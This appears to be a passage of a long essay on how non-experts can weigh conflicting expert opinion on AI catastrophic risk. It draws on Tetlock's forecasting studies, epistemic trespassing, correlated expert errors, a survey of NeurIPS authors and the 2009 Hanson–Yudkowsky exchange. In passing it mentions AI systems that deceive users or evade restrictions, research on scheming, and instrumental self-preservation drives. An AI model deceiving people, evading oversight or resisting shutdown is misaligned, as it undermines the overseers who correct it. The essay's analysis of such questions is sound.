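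The feedback that does arrive may be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked environments" for settings that teach the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so made his hunches come true. With AI, each year without a disaster seems to confirm the sceptics' view, but the years before superintelligence might look the same even if the danger were real. A warning that led people to take precautions could also prevent the disaster it predicted, making the person who gave it look wrong.

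These conditions apply only to intuition, which is all that Kahneman and Klein set out to study. Engineers can calculate the load on a bridge that nobody has built, because they have a tested theory of materials. Someone with a tested theory of how training gives rise to goals could likewise ignore most of the table. But Narayanan and Kapoor complained that no such theory exists, and Hinton calls his own figure a "wild guess", so the conditions apply to it.

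Replacing the experts with a formula wouldn't help either. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas beat human judges in 63 of them and lost in 8. But building a formula requires many similar cases with a measurable outcome, which AI risk lacks.

None of this gives outsiders an advantage, since they have had no practice or feedback either. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* hypothesizes that experts' lead over novices is largest on moderately structured problems and smallest on those with very high or very low structure. That makes sense, because anyone can solve a problem with an obvious method, and an expert has little to work with when a problem has no structure. If the hypothesis holds for AI, machine-learning researchers should be much better than the public at judging present systems, but their lead should be much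 smaller on the risk of catastrophe.

### Whether skill carries over to the next question

How far ahead they remain depends on whether their skill transfers. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2018) draws on psychologists' research on transfer, which goes back more than a century. In a 1941 experiment, researchers told some schoolboys how water bends light, then had the whole group fire BB guns at an underwater target. When the target moved to a different depth, the boys who had heard the explanation needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Psychologists call this near transfer, because the new task is very similar to the old one. Far transfer, to a task that differs in subject or setting, fails much more often. Children in Brazil who worked out prices correctly while selling peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school.

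Skill can also decline gradually as a question moves further from an expert's specialty. When a psychologist gave historians and school pupils conflicting documents about a battle of the American Revolution, the specialists in American history did best, followed by historians of other subjects and then the pupils. Machine-learning researchers judging the AI risk claim may be in roughly the same position as the historians of other subjects, better placed than the public but some way outside their specialty. It isn't clear, though, that anyone corresponds to the specialists in American history.

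Ballantyne, a philosopher, calls experts "epistemic trespassers" when they pass judgement in a field where they lack expertise. His standard example is Linus Pauling, the chemist and double Nobel laureate who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Many important questions are "hybridized", which means they draw on the evidence or skills of several fields, and someone expert in only one of those fields trespasses by answering with confidence.

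The AI risk claim involves machine learning, computer security, biology, economics and politics. Hinton trespasses on other fields when he predicts whether people will act in time, and LeCun does the same when he predicts that countermeasures will keep pace with manipulative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but their case for slow change depends on how organisations take up new tools, which is a question for economists and historians. A philosopher who argues that a trained system would come to seek power may also be trespassing, since this is a claim about what training produces and the philosopher may never have trained a system.

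Ballantyne thinks that experts who realise they are trespassing should become less confident unless they have a good defence, and he considers three.

- The other field has nothing relevant to offer. Some machine-learning researchers would say this of the philosophers' arguments, and some safety researchers would say it of the academic mainstream. Ballantyne accepts the defence against astrology, but warns that it is much easier to call a field worthless than to know that it is.
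- The trespasser's own evidence settles the question. If that were so, somebody would have to explain why informed people are still arguing.
- The trespasser's skill transfers. Here Ballantyne wants to see a record in the new field, much as one would ask a classical pianist who claims to play jazz to sit down and play some.

Very few people in the AI debate can offer any of these. But becoming less confident doesn't mean lowering one's estimate of the danger. A trespasser who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% has as much reason to raise that estimate as one who says 95% has to lower it, so the charge of trespassing can't favour either side.

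Ballantyne allows people to investigate outside their field and to make conditional claims. A machine-learning researcher can say what a system would probably do if a company trained it in a certain way and nobody monitored it, and leave others to say how likely those conditions are. He also recommends working with people from the other fields, which the Delphi panel on AI risks attempted. But he admits that a trespasser is badly placed to know whether a collaborator fairly represents the other field.

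*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply on the blog Noahpinion, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This matters for AI because a field can have the strongest traditional claim to a question without being any good at answering it. If machine-learning researchers were treated as the experts on catastrophe merely because they build the machines, they could dismiss every critic as a trespasser outside their expertise.

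In *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, Mars (2026) goes further than Ballantyne by describing "transitive expert error", which happens when experts apply reasoning that is sound in their own field to another that looks similar but works differently. They recognise familiar patterns and feel no doubt, and other people go on treating them as experts. Mars expects the error to be worst where the two fields share a vocabulary, where people want an immediate answer, and where feedback is slow.

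"Reward" and "goal" have technical meanings in machine learning that differ from their everyday ones. A researcher who thinks of reward as a number used in training may think it is confused to say that a machine wants something, while a philosopher who is used to thinking about human goals may assume that a trained system has them. Journalists ask both to put a percentage on the risk on the spot, and neither may learn for decades whether the estimate was accurate.

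Mars predicts that experts who cross such a boundary will do worse than novices, who at least know to be careful. The paper is theoretical, however, and contains no new data. One of its supporting examples is that surgeons and internists shown identical cases recommend different treatments in line with their training. This suggests that training biases judgement, but not that a layperson would choose a better treatment. Ballantyne explains trespassers' confidence by the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate their grasp of it, but Mars considers that effect largely a statistical artefact.

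### What a novice can go on

An outsider who accepts all this still faces two experts who contradict each other. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001), also a philosopher, compares the problem to that of a juror who did not see the crime. The juror can't check the witnesses' stories against memory, but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Goldman lists five sources of evidence for a novice: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, third-party ratings of them (including degrees and other credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy*, a guide to how non-experts can appraise expert claims, suggests that policy makers ask about almost the same five things.

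Goldman is cautious about judging experts by their arguments, because much of what they say to each other is "esoteric", meaning that only people inside the field can check it. A novice can still notice when one expert answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered. The first probably knows more, though Goldman warns that coaching can produce a quick and polished manner. In the AI dispute, outsiders can assess an unusual number of the premises. For example, a retired manager might judge as well as a programmer whether a company would switch off a profitable system at the first sign of trouble. Watching the exchange has so far been less useful, since even the FRI's adversarial collaboration did not produce an obvious winner.

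Many AI experts have credentials, but these are too narrow to establish expertise on AI risk. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners pass people who have mastered what the examiners regard as the field's basic facts and methods. A doctorate in machine learning is therefore good evidence of knowledge about present systems, but there is no doctorate in forecasting whether humans will lose control of AI. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, hold that expertise should lead to superior performance that the expert can reproduce, and note that some researchers instead identify experts through nominations by peers. A Turing Award for deep learning reflects both peer nomination and results that others have reproduced many times, but it recognises technical work rather than skill in forecasting AI risk.

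Evidence that interests may bias people is easy to find on every side, so it doesn't settle much. People who speak against their own interest still deserve some extra weight. Track records would help most, because a novice can use them without understanding the subject, but for AI risk they cover only smaller predictions.

Goldman also allows for a weaker kind of expert, someone who knows the existing evidence and what the leading figures make of it, whether or not their own answer is right. AI risk has many experts of this kind, and an outsider can learn from them what the dispute is about, even if they can't tell which side is right.

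### Why a hundred experts may count as three

That leaves the number of experts on each side, but opinions that merely repeat one another add nothing. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Few scientists follow anyone so slavishly, but many have read the same papers and had the same teachers, so they may make the same mistakes.

A standard piece of statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity, and their errors are equally large on average and don't lean in a known direction. The variance of an estimate is the average of its squared error. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistake. Then

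variance of the average = (variance of one estimate ÷ *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0, the bracket equals 1, and averaging 100 estimates cuts the variance to a hundredth. When the errors are correlated, part of each error is common to everyone and doesn't cancel out, which is why the bracket grows. The number of fully independent experts whose average would be equally accurate is

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

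If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, the effective number of independent experts in a group of 100 is 100 divided by 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding another 100 experts of the same kind barely raises this number, because it can never exceed 1/*r*. At that correlation, all 1,580 respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey would also count as about 3.3. Adding 100 people from a different field, with the same correlation among themselves but errors unrelated to the first group's, would double the effective number to about 6.5. So the first few economists or security specialists someone consults can add more than another thousand machine-learning researchers.

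Nobody has measured the correlation between AI experts' errors, and 0.3 is only an illustration. At 0.05, 100 experts would count as about 17 independent ones. Using one correlation for every pair of experts is also unrealistic, since colleagues in the same laboratory presumably share more errors than strangers do. A larger sample still gives a better estimate of what researchers believe, even when it adds little evidence about whether they are right.

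Opinions within each camp are probably substantially correlated, because safety researchers have close ties and many conference authors likely rely on the same general impression. But people who share a source can still judge its claims independently. A researcher who first read the argument on LessWrong, but would have dropped it on finding a flaw, adds information by continuing to hold it. Safety researchers often disagree with each other, which is a sign of this independence.

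### Judging a whole field

An entire field can also be unsound, and then its credentials and consensus give little reason to trust it. A LessWrong post from 2011, *Some Heuristics for Evaluating the Soundness of the Academic Mainstream*, offers two quick tests. The first is whether capable people can still make honest careers by solving interesting problems in the field. If they can't, they are unlikely to admit it and find other work, and may instead keep producing papers that look like science. The second is whether ideology or money pushes researchers towards particular answers. The post argues that this pressure does more damage than a shortage of solvable problems, and that macroeconomics suffers from both.

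AI research now easily passes the test of having solvable problems, at least in building systems, though in 2011 the author thought that parts of computer science had run out of them. It does less well on financial interests, because companies have enormous sums at stake in AI and some of them vet what their staff publish about its dangers. This pressure is weaker on claims about whether a new method works, since a company that fools itself about that will soon have a worse product. A reader could therefore trust the field's engineering results and still be wary of what it reports about risk.

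AI safety research has a more mixed result on whether its problems are solvable. Researchers can test whether a present system deceives its users or evades its restrictions, and can improve the tests when they fail. They can't yet run an experiment on a superintelligence, so by the post's reasoning, clever-looking work is likely to replace progress there. The warning that research on scheming could repeat the failures of ape-language research describes much the same danger. The field does badly on outside pressure, because it depends on a few like-minded donors.

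Both fields, then, fail the test of ideology and money on the question of catastrophe. The post's author treats failing as a reason not to dismiss contrarians (people who reject what most recognised experts believe), but not as a reason to think they are right. In AI, it isn't clear who the contrarians are, since LeCun and Yudkowsky both reject the median researcher's view.

Nobody has tested these heuristics. The author says they come from personal observation, and one commenter replied that nobody could confirm them without an independent way of knowing which fields are healthy. Climate science suggests how they can go wrong. The author raises a "big red flag" over the field because of the ideology involved, and advises against dismissing its contrarians out of hand. Another commenter, once sceptical about global warming, used a knowledge of physics to work through several of the contrarians'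 main arguments and reported that the academic researchers won "6-0 6-0 6-0". Climate science was under political pressure, but anyone who judged it by that alone would have given its critics more credit than their arguments deserved.

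## Can expert judgement be worse than none?

Someone who decides that a field's judgement is unsound can ignore its opinions, correct them, or believe the opposite. Critics of expert opinion on AI risk sometimes switch between these responses, but each depends on a different fact about the experts.

Expert opinion could be faulty in the same three ways as a thermometer. Nobody can learn anything from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees. With one that always reads three degrees too high, anyone who knows this can subtract three and get the right temperature. The third kind of faulty thermometer gives a lower reading as the room gets warmer. Only this last kind of fault makes expert opinion negatively useful, meaning that experts give a verdict more often when it is false than when it is true.

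### How a dismissal could raise the alarm

Suppose a listener thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. Out of 1,000 such dangers, 100 would be real and 900 imaginary. If experts dismiss 60% of the real ones and 90% of the imaginary ones, they make 60 wrong dismissals and 810 correct ones. Hearing an expert dismiss the danger should therefore lower the listener's belief to 60 in 870, or about 7%, so the dismissal is some evidence even though these experts miss most real dangers.

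The table gives the result for this case and two others. The last column shows what the listener should believe if the same experts warn of the danger instead.

| Experts dismiss it if real | Experts dismiss it if imaginary | Belief after a dismissal | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 7% | 31% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 70% | 12.5% | 3.6% |

If experts dismiss 90% of real dangers and 90% of imaginary ones, their dismissals carry no information. If they dismiss 90% of real dangers but only 70% of imaginary ones, a dismissal should make the listener more worried. This requires something that makes experts more likely to dismiss a danger when it is real. Carelessness, greed or fear of ridicule isn't enough if it affects them just as much when the danger is imaginary.

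Even if these experts dismissed real dangers more often than imaginary ones, their dismissal wouldn't justify much alarm, because they dismiss most dangers whatever the facts. For their dismissal to raise a listener's estimate that a danger is real from 10% to 50%, they would have to dismiss real dangers nine times as often as imaginary ones (a likelihood ratio of 9). That is possible only if they dismiss no more than about 11% of imaginary dangers. These experts dismiss far more than that, so a listener may learn nothing from their dismissal but has no reason to become that much more worried.

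### Whether the pressures on experts grow with the danger

The most familiar reason to distrust experts who call AI safe is that their income may depend on AI. That gives them a reason to call it safe whether or not it is, which by itself only makes their reassurance weaker evidence. Their reassurance would be evidence of danger only if systems powerful enough to be dangerous are also worth more money, so that the pressure to dismiss the danger is greatest when the danger is real.

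That is plausible, but more powerful systems also give researchers more to worry about, and lately the worry seems to have had the stronger effect. As investment in AI grew, the median estimate in the AI Impacts surveys rose, and many people at AI companies signed July's letter. Pay may have kept those numbers lower than they would otherwise have been, which would mean it biased the experts towards reassurance but did not reverse their judgement.

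Until recently, a researcher who talked about AI killing everyone risked looking like a crank. Suppose fear of this silences most worried experts, so that experts dismiss the danger 90% of the time if it is real and 97% if it is not. A dismissal then lowers a 10% belief in the danger only to about 9%, because nearly every expert would dismiss the danger either way. A warning raises that belief to 27%. The stigma makes reassurance weak evidence and warnings strong evidence, but it never makes reassurance a sign of danger. If alarm became fashionable, a sceptic's dismissal would be the stronger evidence.

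Some researchers may not have reached a verdict. A contributor to *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an online discussion, suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't consider literal extinction as a possible outcome. The same contributor recalls that early in the COVID pandemic many people, including epidemiologists, said there was too little evidence that masks worked, but didn't suggest wearing them anyway. An expert who says "there is no evidence" may only be describing the state of the research. A listener could mistake this for "the chance is very low" whether or not the danger was real.

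In theory, selection in who stays in the job can make an expert's reassurance a sign of danger. Imagine 100 researchers building AI who judge its danger fairly well. If the danger is imaginary, 30 of them worry but nobody resigns, so 70% of those building AI dismiss the danger. If the danger is real, 46 worry and 40 of those resign, so 54 of the remaining 60, or 90%, dismiss it. The bottom row of the table shows these rates. Because builders are more likely to dismiss the danger when it is real, an outsider who asks one of them and hears that all is well should become more worried.

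The outsider in this example goes wrong by asking only current employees. If they could ask all 100, including those who left, the dismissal rates would be 54% and 70%, and a dismissal would lower their belief to about 8%. The example also assumes mass resignations in one case and none in the other, whereas real AI companies still employ many worried people, such as Hubinger at Anthropic. Still, the example is a good reason to find out what former employees think before relying on current ones.

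Risk research attracts people who already fear AI, which makes each of its warnings weaker evidence. If researchers who looked closely and found nothing to fear moved on to other work, those who stayed might even be most unanimous about the danger when there was none. But someone who studied the question, became worried and only then changed career joined the field because of the evidence, which is a good reason to join.

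Dismissing a risk can also help cause a disaster, because engineers who think a system is harmless take fewer precautions. Disasters might then actually be more common after confident reassurance than after warnings. This affects forecasts of what will happen more than claims about how hard advanced AI is to control, since that difficulty doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Pay, departures and complacency could reverse expert judgement, but only under special conditions. The other mechanisms weaken it or shift it in one direction.

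### Specialists with one big theory

The best-known evidence that expertise can make forecasts worse comes from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over almost 20 years, Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people whose work involved political or economic prediction. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question typically had three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts gave each outcome a probability, and Tetlock compared their forecasts with a "chimp" strategy that gave every outcome a probability of one third.

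On average, the experts barely beat random guessing, and they lost to a simple rule that recent trends would continue. Their accuracy depended more on their style of thinking than on their qualifications or politics. Tetlock called some of them "hedgehogs", who very confidently applied one big theory to everything, and others "foxes", who combined many ideas and doubted all of them. Dan Gardner and Tetlock reported in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that random guessing would have soundly beaten the hedgehogs, while the foxes would have beaten random guessing by a small margin.

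Hedgehogs who specialised in the subject did especially badly on long-term forecasts. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, gives two possible reasons: their theories became less accurate the further ahead they stretched them, and knowing more made them less flexible. Tetlock (2007), in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, said that hedgehogs did worse even than attentive non-specialists. Experts as a whole, though, forecast no better or worse in their own field than outside it. Tetlock's finding is therefore about one kind of specialist, and the common summary that experts are worse than chimps is wrong.

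An expert can score worse than the chimp and still be right more often than chance. One common scoring rule takes the gap between each outcome's forecast probability and its result (1 if it occurred, 0 if it didn't), squares the gaps and adds them up, so lower scores are better. On a question with three outcomes, the chimp gives each a one-third probability and always scores 0.67. An expert who declares one outcome certain scores 0 if right and 2 if wrong, and so has to be right more than two-thirds of the time to beat the chimp on average.

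Suppose this expert is right half the time. The average score is then 1, far worse than the chimp's, even though random guesses would be right only a third of the time. A listener who treated every "certain" as 50%, and split the other 50% evenly between the remaining outcomes, would average 0.625 and beat the chimp. The expert knows something useful but is overconfident. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs were more often wrong than right when they were boldest, but with three outcomes to choose from, they could still have done better than chance.

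Tetlock's other figures also suggest that experts were overconfident rather than wrong about which outcomes were more likely. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), he said that when experts were 90% confident, they were right about 70% of the time. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly so happened anyway. That is a poor record, but one in three of all outcomes came true, so the events experts called impossible were still less likely than average to happen. Experts may have identified these events partly by knowing that things usually stay as they are, which a listener can learn without an expert.

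The 15% figure comes from questions about matters such as elections and economic growth, and there is no similar record of dismissals of AI catastrophe. We therefore can't conclude from it that an AI catastrophe is at least 15% likely whenever an expert calls it impossible.

The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts gives a further reason to doubt that they leaned away from the truth as a group. Collins reports that this average was about as accurate as the foxes' average, and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs. The hedgehogs' mistakes largely cancelled because they held different theories, whereas averaging would have preserved an error they all shared. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that hedgehogs include both "doomster" and "boomster" types. Averaging would not cancel errors in this way in a field whose members all held the same big theory.

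Some AI optimists and some pessimists reason from one big idea, such as that technology always spreads slowly or that greater intelligence always wins control. Outsiders probably hear too much from these people because, as Tetlock said in the same interview, the media flock to confident pundits with a powerful story.

Tetlock's results don't clearly favour either camp. Experts overpredicted change more than non-specialists did, which would count against forecasts of sudden upheaval. But Tetlock also said that people expect too much change in the short term and too little in the long term. His long-range questions were about events years ahead, while much of the AI dispute is about decades.

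In Cato Unbound, the finance professor John Cochrane defended the hedgehogs, experts who rely on one big idea. Tetlock had asked what would happen, but Cochrane thought a simple theory was most useful for predicting the effects of a particular policy. He gave the example of Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not bring unemployment down and would end in stagflation. Much of the case for AI risk is also conditional, because it concerns what would happen if companies built a certain kind of system.

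Gardner and Tetlock replied that the idea deserved a test, but they doubted it. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, because a forecaster can always say that the condition was not quite met. There was also considerable evidence that experts become less accurate as they judge more complicated combinations of events. Theorists of AI risk, or the theorists who disagree with them, may therefore know more than Tetlock's hedgehogs did, but Cochrane's defence doesn't show that they do.

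In Tetlock's study, the Berkeley undergraduates he used as unsophisticated forecasters did worst, far behind the experts. Whether expert judgement is worse than none depends on what replaces it, and an outsider's own hunch may be worse than either an expert's forecast or random guessing.

### What AI experts know about the case for risk

If experts dismiss AI risk without knowing the arguments for it, their dismissals are weak evidence. Field (2025) tried to measure how well experts know these arguments in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 replies. About two-thirds were from academics, 16% from people in industry and 9% from safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study.

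Field asked how well they knew several technical terms, including "instrumental convergence". This is the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is, and it is a basic step in many arguments for AI risk. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all, which the survey's own figures contradict.)

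Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, which fits the suspicion about pay. But fewer than 20 people from industry took part, so the difference could easily be chance.

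People who were more familiar with "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. On this view, such sceptics might change their minds if they studied the arguments.

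Causation could equally run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it, and those who find the first few arguments weak probably stop reading. Knowing the terms is also an imperfect test of understanding. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many people must have accepted something like the idea without knowing its name well.

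The safety researchers in the sample may account for part of the pattern. Field found that only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Safety researchers strongly rejected the statement. If all of them knew the term and none agreed, they would make up about two-fifths of the familiar group. Excluding them would raise agreement in that group to about 25%, narrowing the gap from 26 percentage points to about 16.

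Field also ran an experiment that bears on the direction of causation. Respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that avoided the subject of existential risk. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence against the view that sceptics just haven't encountered the arguments. But the reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got past this stage, roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

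The sceptics in the FRI's adversarial collaboration had months to consider the arguments, and they hardly changed their views either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that they typically found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but would change their views if AI demonstrated dangerous capabilities in the real world. Most of these sceptics were forecasters, so they can't be treated as representative of the researchers in Field's survey, but they do show that someone can know the arguments well and still want a different kind of evidence.

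Field's survey may also have attracted people interested in AI safety, because the consent form mentioned the subject. AI Impacts kept the invitations to its own survey vague, offered money and said it wanted to ask about "progress in the field", according to its *AI hopes and fears in numbers*.

Whichever explanation is right, the survey doesn't show that an AI expert's opinion is a reason to believe the opposite. People who dismiss the danger because they have never studied it would presumably do so whether or not it was real, so their dismissals are weak evidence against it. If instead people learn the vocabulary because they are worried, knowing it gives their warnings less authority than it seems to.

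### Applying the same rule to warnings

Showing that experts tend to be wrong about which dangers are real requires an independent record of which dangers were real. No such record exists for AI catastrophe. Someone who finds the arguments for danger convincing may reasonably conclude that experts who disagree are unreliable on this subject. But they can't then treat the disagreement as further evidence of danger. Their only ground for calling the experts unreliable was the arguments themselves, so they would be counting those arguments twice.

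Other industries might supply past cases in which experts dismissed a danger, but a fair list is hard to make. People remember the experts who called something safe shortly before it killed people, but seldom remember the many fears that experts correctly dismissed. A list made from memory would therefore make almost any group of experts look worse than no experts at all.

A critic of experts also has to judge them by the same standard when the experts change their minds. Suppose someone put AI researchers in the bottom row of the table while the field was mostly dismissive, and became more worried as a result. When the same researchers begin to warn of danger, that person should be reassured and lower their belief from 10% to 3.6%. Someone who put the researchers in the middle row should stay at 10%. Neither person can cite Hinton's estimate, July's letter or the AI Impacts median as a reason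 for alarm.

If a group's warnings are evidence of danger, its reassurances must be evidence against it, but one can be much stronger evidence than the other, as in the example about reputation. Someone can therefore consistently give little weight to the earlier dismissals and much weight to the present alarm, but only if they accept that the dismissals were at least weak evidence against danger.

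The best reply is that the experts' circumstances have changed. Earlier researchers dismissed the danger without much thought (Yudkowsky has accused them of snap judgements), while today's warnings are based on more study and often go against the interests of the people who give them. If so, the field's dismissal rates from ten years ago no longer apply, and it is reasonable to trust the later opinions more.

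The point about self-interest applies more to company employees who hold shares than to safety researchers or chief executives. Giving a warning is also less risky than it once was, so a new warning deserves less extra weight for the courage it takes.

Some researchers became more worried about AI risk by studying it, but it's doubtful that researchers as a whole did. In Field's recent survey, most respondents barely knew one of the central terms in the debate. The median risk estimate in such a group may have risen because people looked into the question, or because they noticed that famous colleagues were worried.

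Tetlock's results give some reason to take an expert's change of mind seriously. Collins reports that foxes who were surprised by events changed their beliefs only about 59% as much as probability theory required, and hedgehogs only 19% as much. Experts who visibly change their minds may therefore have had strong reasons. But Tetlock's experts were responding to forecasts that had already proved wrong, and no event has yet shown who is right about AI catastrophe.

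The sceptics in the FRI's collaboration studied the question at length, and most had no obvious stake in selling AI, but their median estimate of the risk was still 0.12%. If study and independence from the industry are good reasons to trust people who have become alarmed, they are also reasons to give these sceptics some weight.

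## May an outsider reject the expert view on the strength of the arguments?

An outsider who finds fault with the experts still has to decide what to believe. They could read the arguments and judge them directly, but someone who doesn't know enough to join a field may not be able to correct it either. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on LessWrong in 2009, with AI risk as their test case, and much of the later debate makes the same points.

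### The 2009 exchange

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, had convened a panel on AI's long-term future. The panel said it had reviewed earlier writings about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Its members were sceptical overall about such an explosion and about any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to explain how people of that standing could disagree with him.

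Yudkowsky thought the experts had probably made a snap judgement. A serious analysis would break the question into parts and give reasons for each, and he didn't expect that from specialists in narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks). He compared them to the physicist Lord Kelvin, who dismissed flying machines as ridiculous while the Wright brothers used "actual math". He called his suspicion only a starting presumption, which he would drop as soon as someone showed him an analysis. He would "certainly sit up and take notice" if a critic redrew his feedback loop for an intelligence explosion and showed that the new version fitted history equally well. He applied the same presumption to enthusiasts who thought superintelligence would come soon and do no harm.

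Hanson replied that world-class experts almost surely knew something relevant that Yudkowsky didn't. He added that they knew people like Yudkowsky had thought about the subject at length, and that their decision to still give it only limited attention was itself an expert judgement. Yudkowsky answered, "They have no idea I exist." Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky had done little to change this. He had not put his main arguments into a compact paper for a standard journal or asked the panel's members for their reasons. As long as neither side approached the other, Yudkowsky could keep saying that he had seen no analysis.

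As a test, Hanson proposed considering what intelligent observers would conclude if they knew nothing about AI but could see each side's credentials, how long each had spent on the topic, and how much effort each had put into engaging the other. If these observers would be far less confident in Yudkowsky's conclusions than he was, he must believe he had information they lacked. Perhaps his arguments were much more persuasive than they looked from outside. But persuasive arguments usually leave visible signs, such as experts who change their minds, and he would have to explain why there were so few.

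Yudkowsky was right that a snap judgement carries little information. It wasn't clear whether the panel had made one, because the part of its report under discussion listed no arguments. Another participant wondered whether panel members feared for their funding, and whether a joint report would have mentioned a worried minority. The panel's scepticism was therefore fairly weak evidence.

But discounting the panel only returns a listener to what they believed before hearing from it. The rest of Yudkowsky's confidence had to come from his arguments, which Hanson's observers couldn't assess.

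It still seems reasonable to presume that the average AI researcher has made only a snap judgement, since few of Field's respondents knew instrumental convergence well. By Yudkowsky's own rule, though, that presumption no longer covers critics who have shown their work, such as Narayanan and Kapoor or the sceptics in the FRI's adversarial collaboration. Hanson's observers would now see that prominent researchers and many employees of AI companies share the worry, which is the kind of visible sign he said was missing. That sign supports concern about AI much better than it supports near-certainty of disaster.

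### Hanson's four excuses

Hanson's post *Contrarian Excuses*, which grew out of the exchange, accepted that contrarians are sometimes right but argued that their views are less accurate on average than standard ones. An honest contrarian should therefore admit that neutral outsiders are right to start out doubtful, though they may still find the view probable enough to investigate. A contrarian who wants more than that should point to a sign, visible to outsiders, that tends to accompany being right. Hanson thought most contrarians offered one of four excuses instead.

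The reply that "they laughed at Galileo too" proves only that a rejected view can be true. People on either side of the AI dispute can use it, since LeCun and Yudkowsky both hold views far from the median researcher's. People who worry about AI also need it less than most contrarians do, because even a 5% chance of catastrophe is worth investigating, and Hanson already allows for that.

Hanson agrees that standard experts are biased, but sees at least as many biases among contrarians. Both camps in the AI dispute have such biases, so accusing the experts of bias helps critics only if they can show that they are less biased than the experts.

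Believing that the experts are ignorant also supports only wide uncertainty, not the opposite of what they believe. In October 2009, Hanson asked the economist Arnold Kling whether there were subjects on which he deferred. Kling replied in the comments on Econlib that he didn't defer to AI experts, because they seemed ignorant, but that he wasn't claiming to know more than they did. That position is consistent. But Kling also thought he understood enough climate science to see that its researchers were "quite ignorant", so an outsider's impression of ignorance can't be worth very much.

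If people who believe in a danger have written about it in more detail than their critics, their argument deserves a hearing, but the detail isn't a reason to believe it. Believers write at length and people who don't believe in the danger work on other things, so the amount of writing mostly measures interest. In 2009 Yudkowsky's case was spread over many blog posts, which he offered to collect and summarise if a senior researcher asked. One reader told him that nobody in academia would read that much blog material for answers that belonged in a short paper. Detail is still useful because it lets critics check an argument, which they can't do with a bare opinion.

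The excuse "few who study us disagree" sounds the most reasonable, because most people who haven't studied a subject have little to contribute. Hanson objects that advocates have more patience for their own material than critics do. If critics read it anyway, advocates can produce more, or complain that the critics lack the right kind of training.

Agreement among people who have studied an idea can be misleading, because those who already find it appealing may be more likely to study it. Suppose that 100 of a field's 1,000 researchers find an idea appealing from the start. Half of them study it, which is 50 people, but only 5% of the other 900 do, which is 45. Even if the arguments persuade nobody, 53% of the 95 who have studied the idea accept it, compared with 10% of the whole field.

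Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a real example in *Is my view contrarian?* (2014). Most scholars who specialise in arguments about God's existence are theists, but nearly all of them were theists before they knew the arguments. One reader replied that the same must be true of specialists in AI's dangers. Another objected that parents don't raise their children to fear AI, so people have to meet the arguments before they can believe them. A third answered that anybody can pick up the fear from *The Terminator*.

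So the claim isn't always an excuse. Biologists can fairly say that few people who study evolution reject it, because students arrive with varied beliefs and many leave with different ones. It is useful to know whether people change their minds as they learn, especially those who began as opponents. It also helps if advocates say in advance how much a critic must read, so that they can't raise the requirement later.

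On AI risk, this evidence doesn't support the advocates much. Neither Field's short texts nor the FRI's long discussions produced a clear change of mind. Some critics are also well informed. Goertzel rejects Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in his own piece, *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*. He has known Yudkowsky since the late 1990s, and in 2000 Yudkowsky visited his company and urged it to stop trying to build AGI, or at least to think hard about safety.

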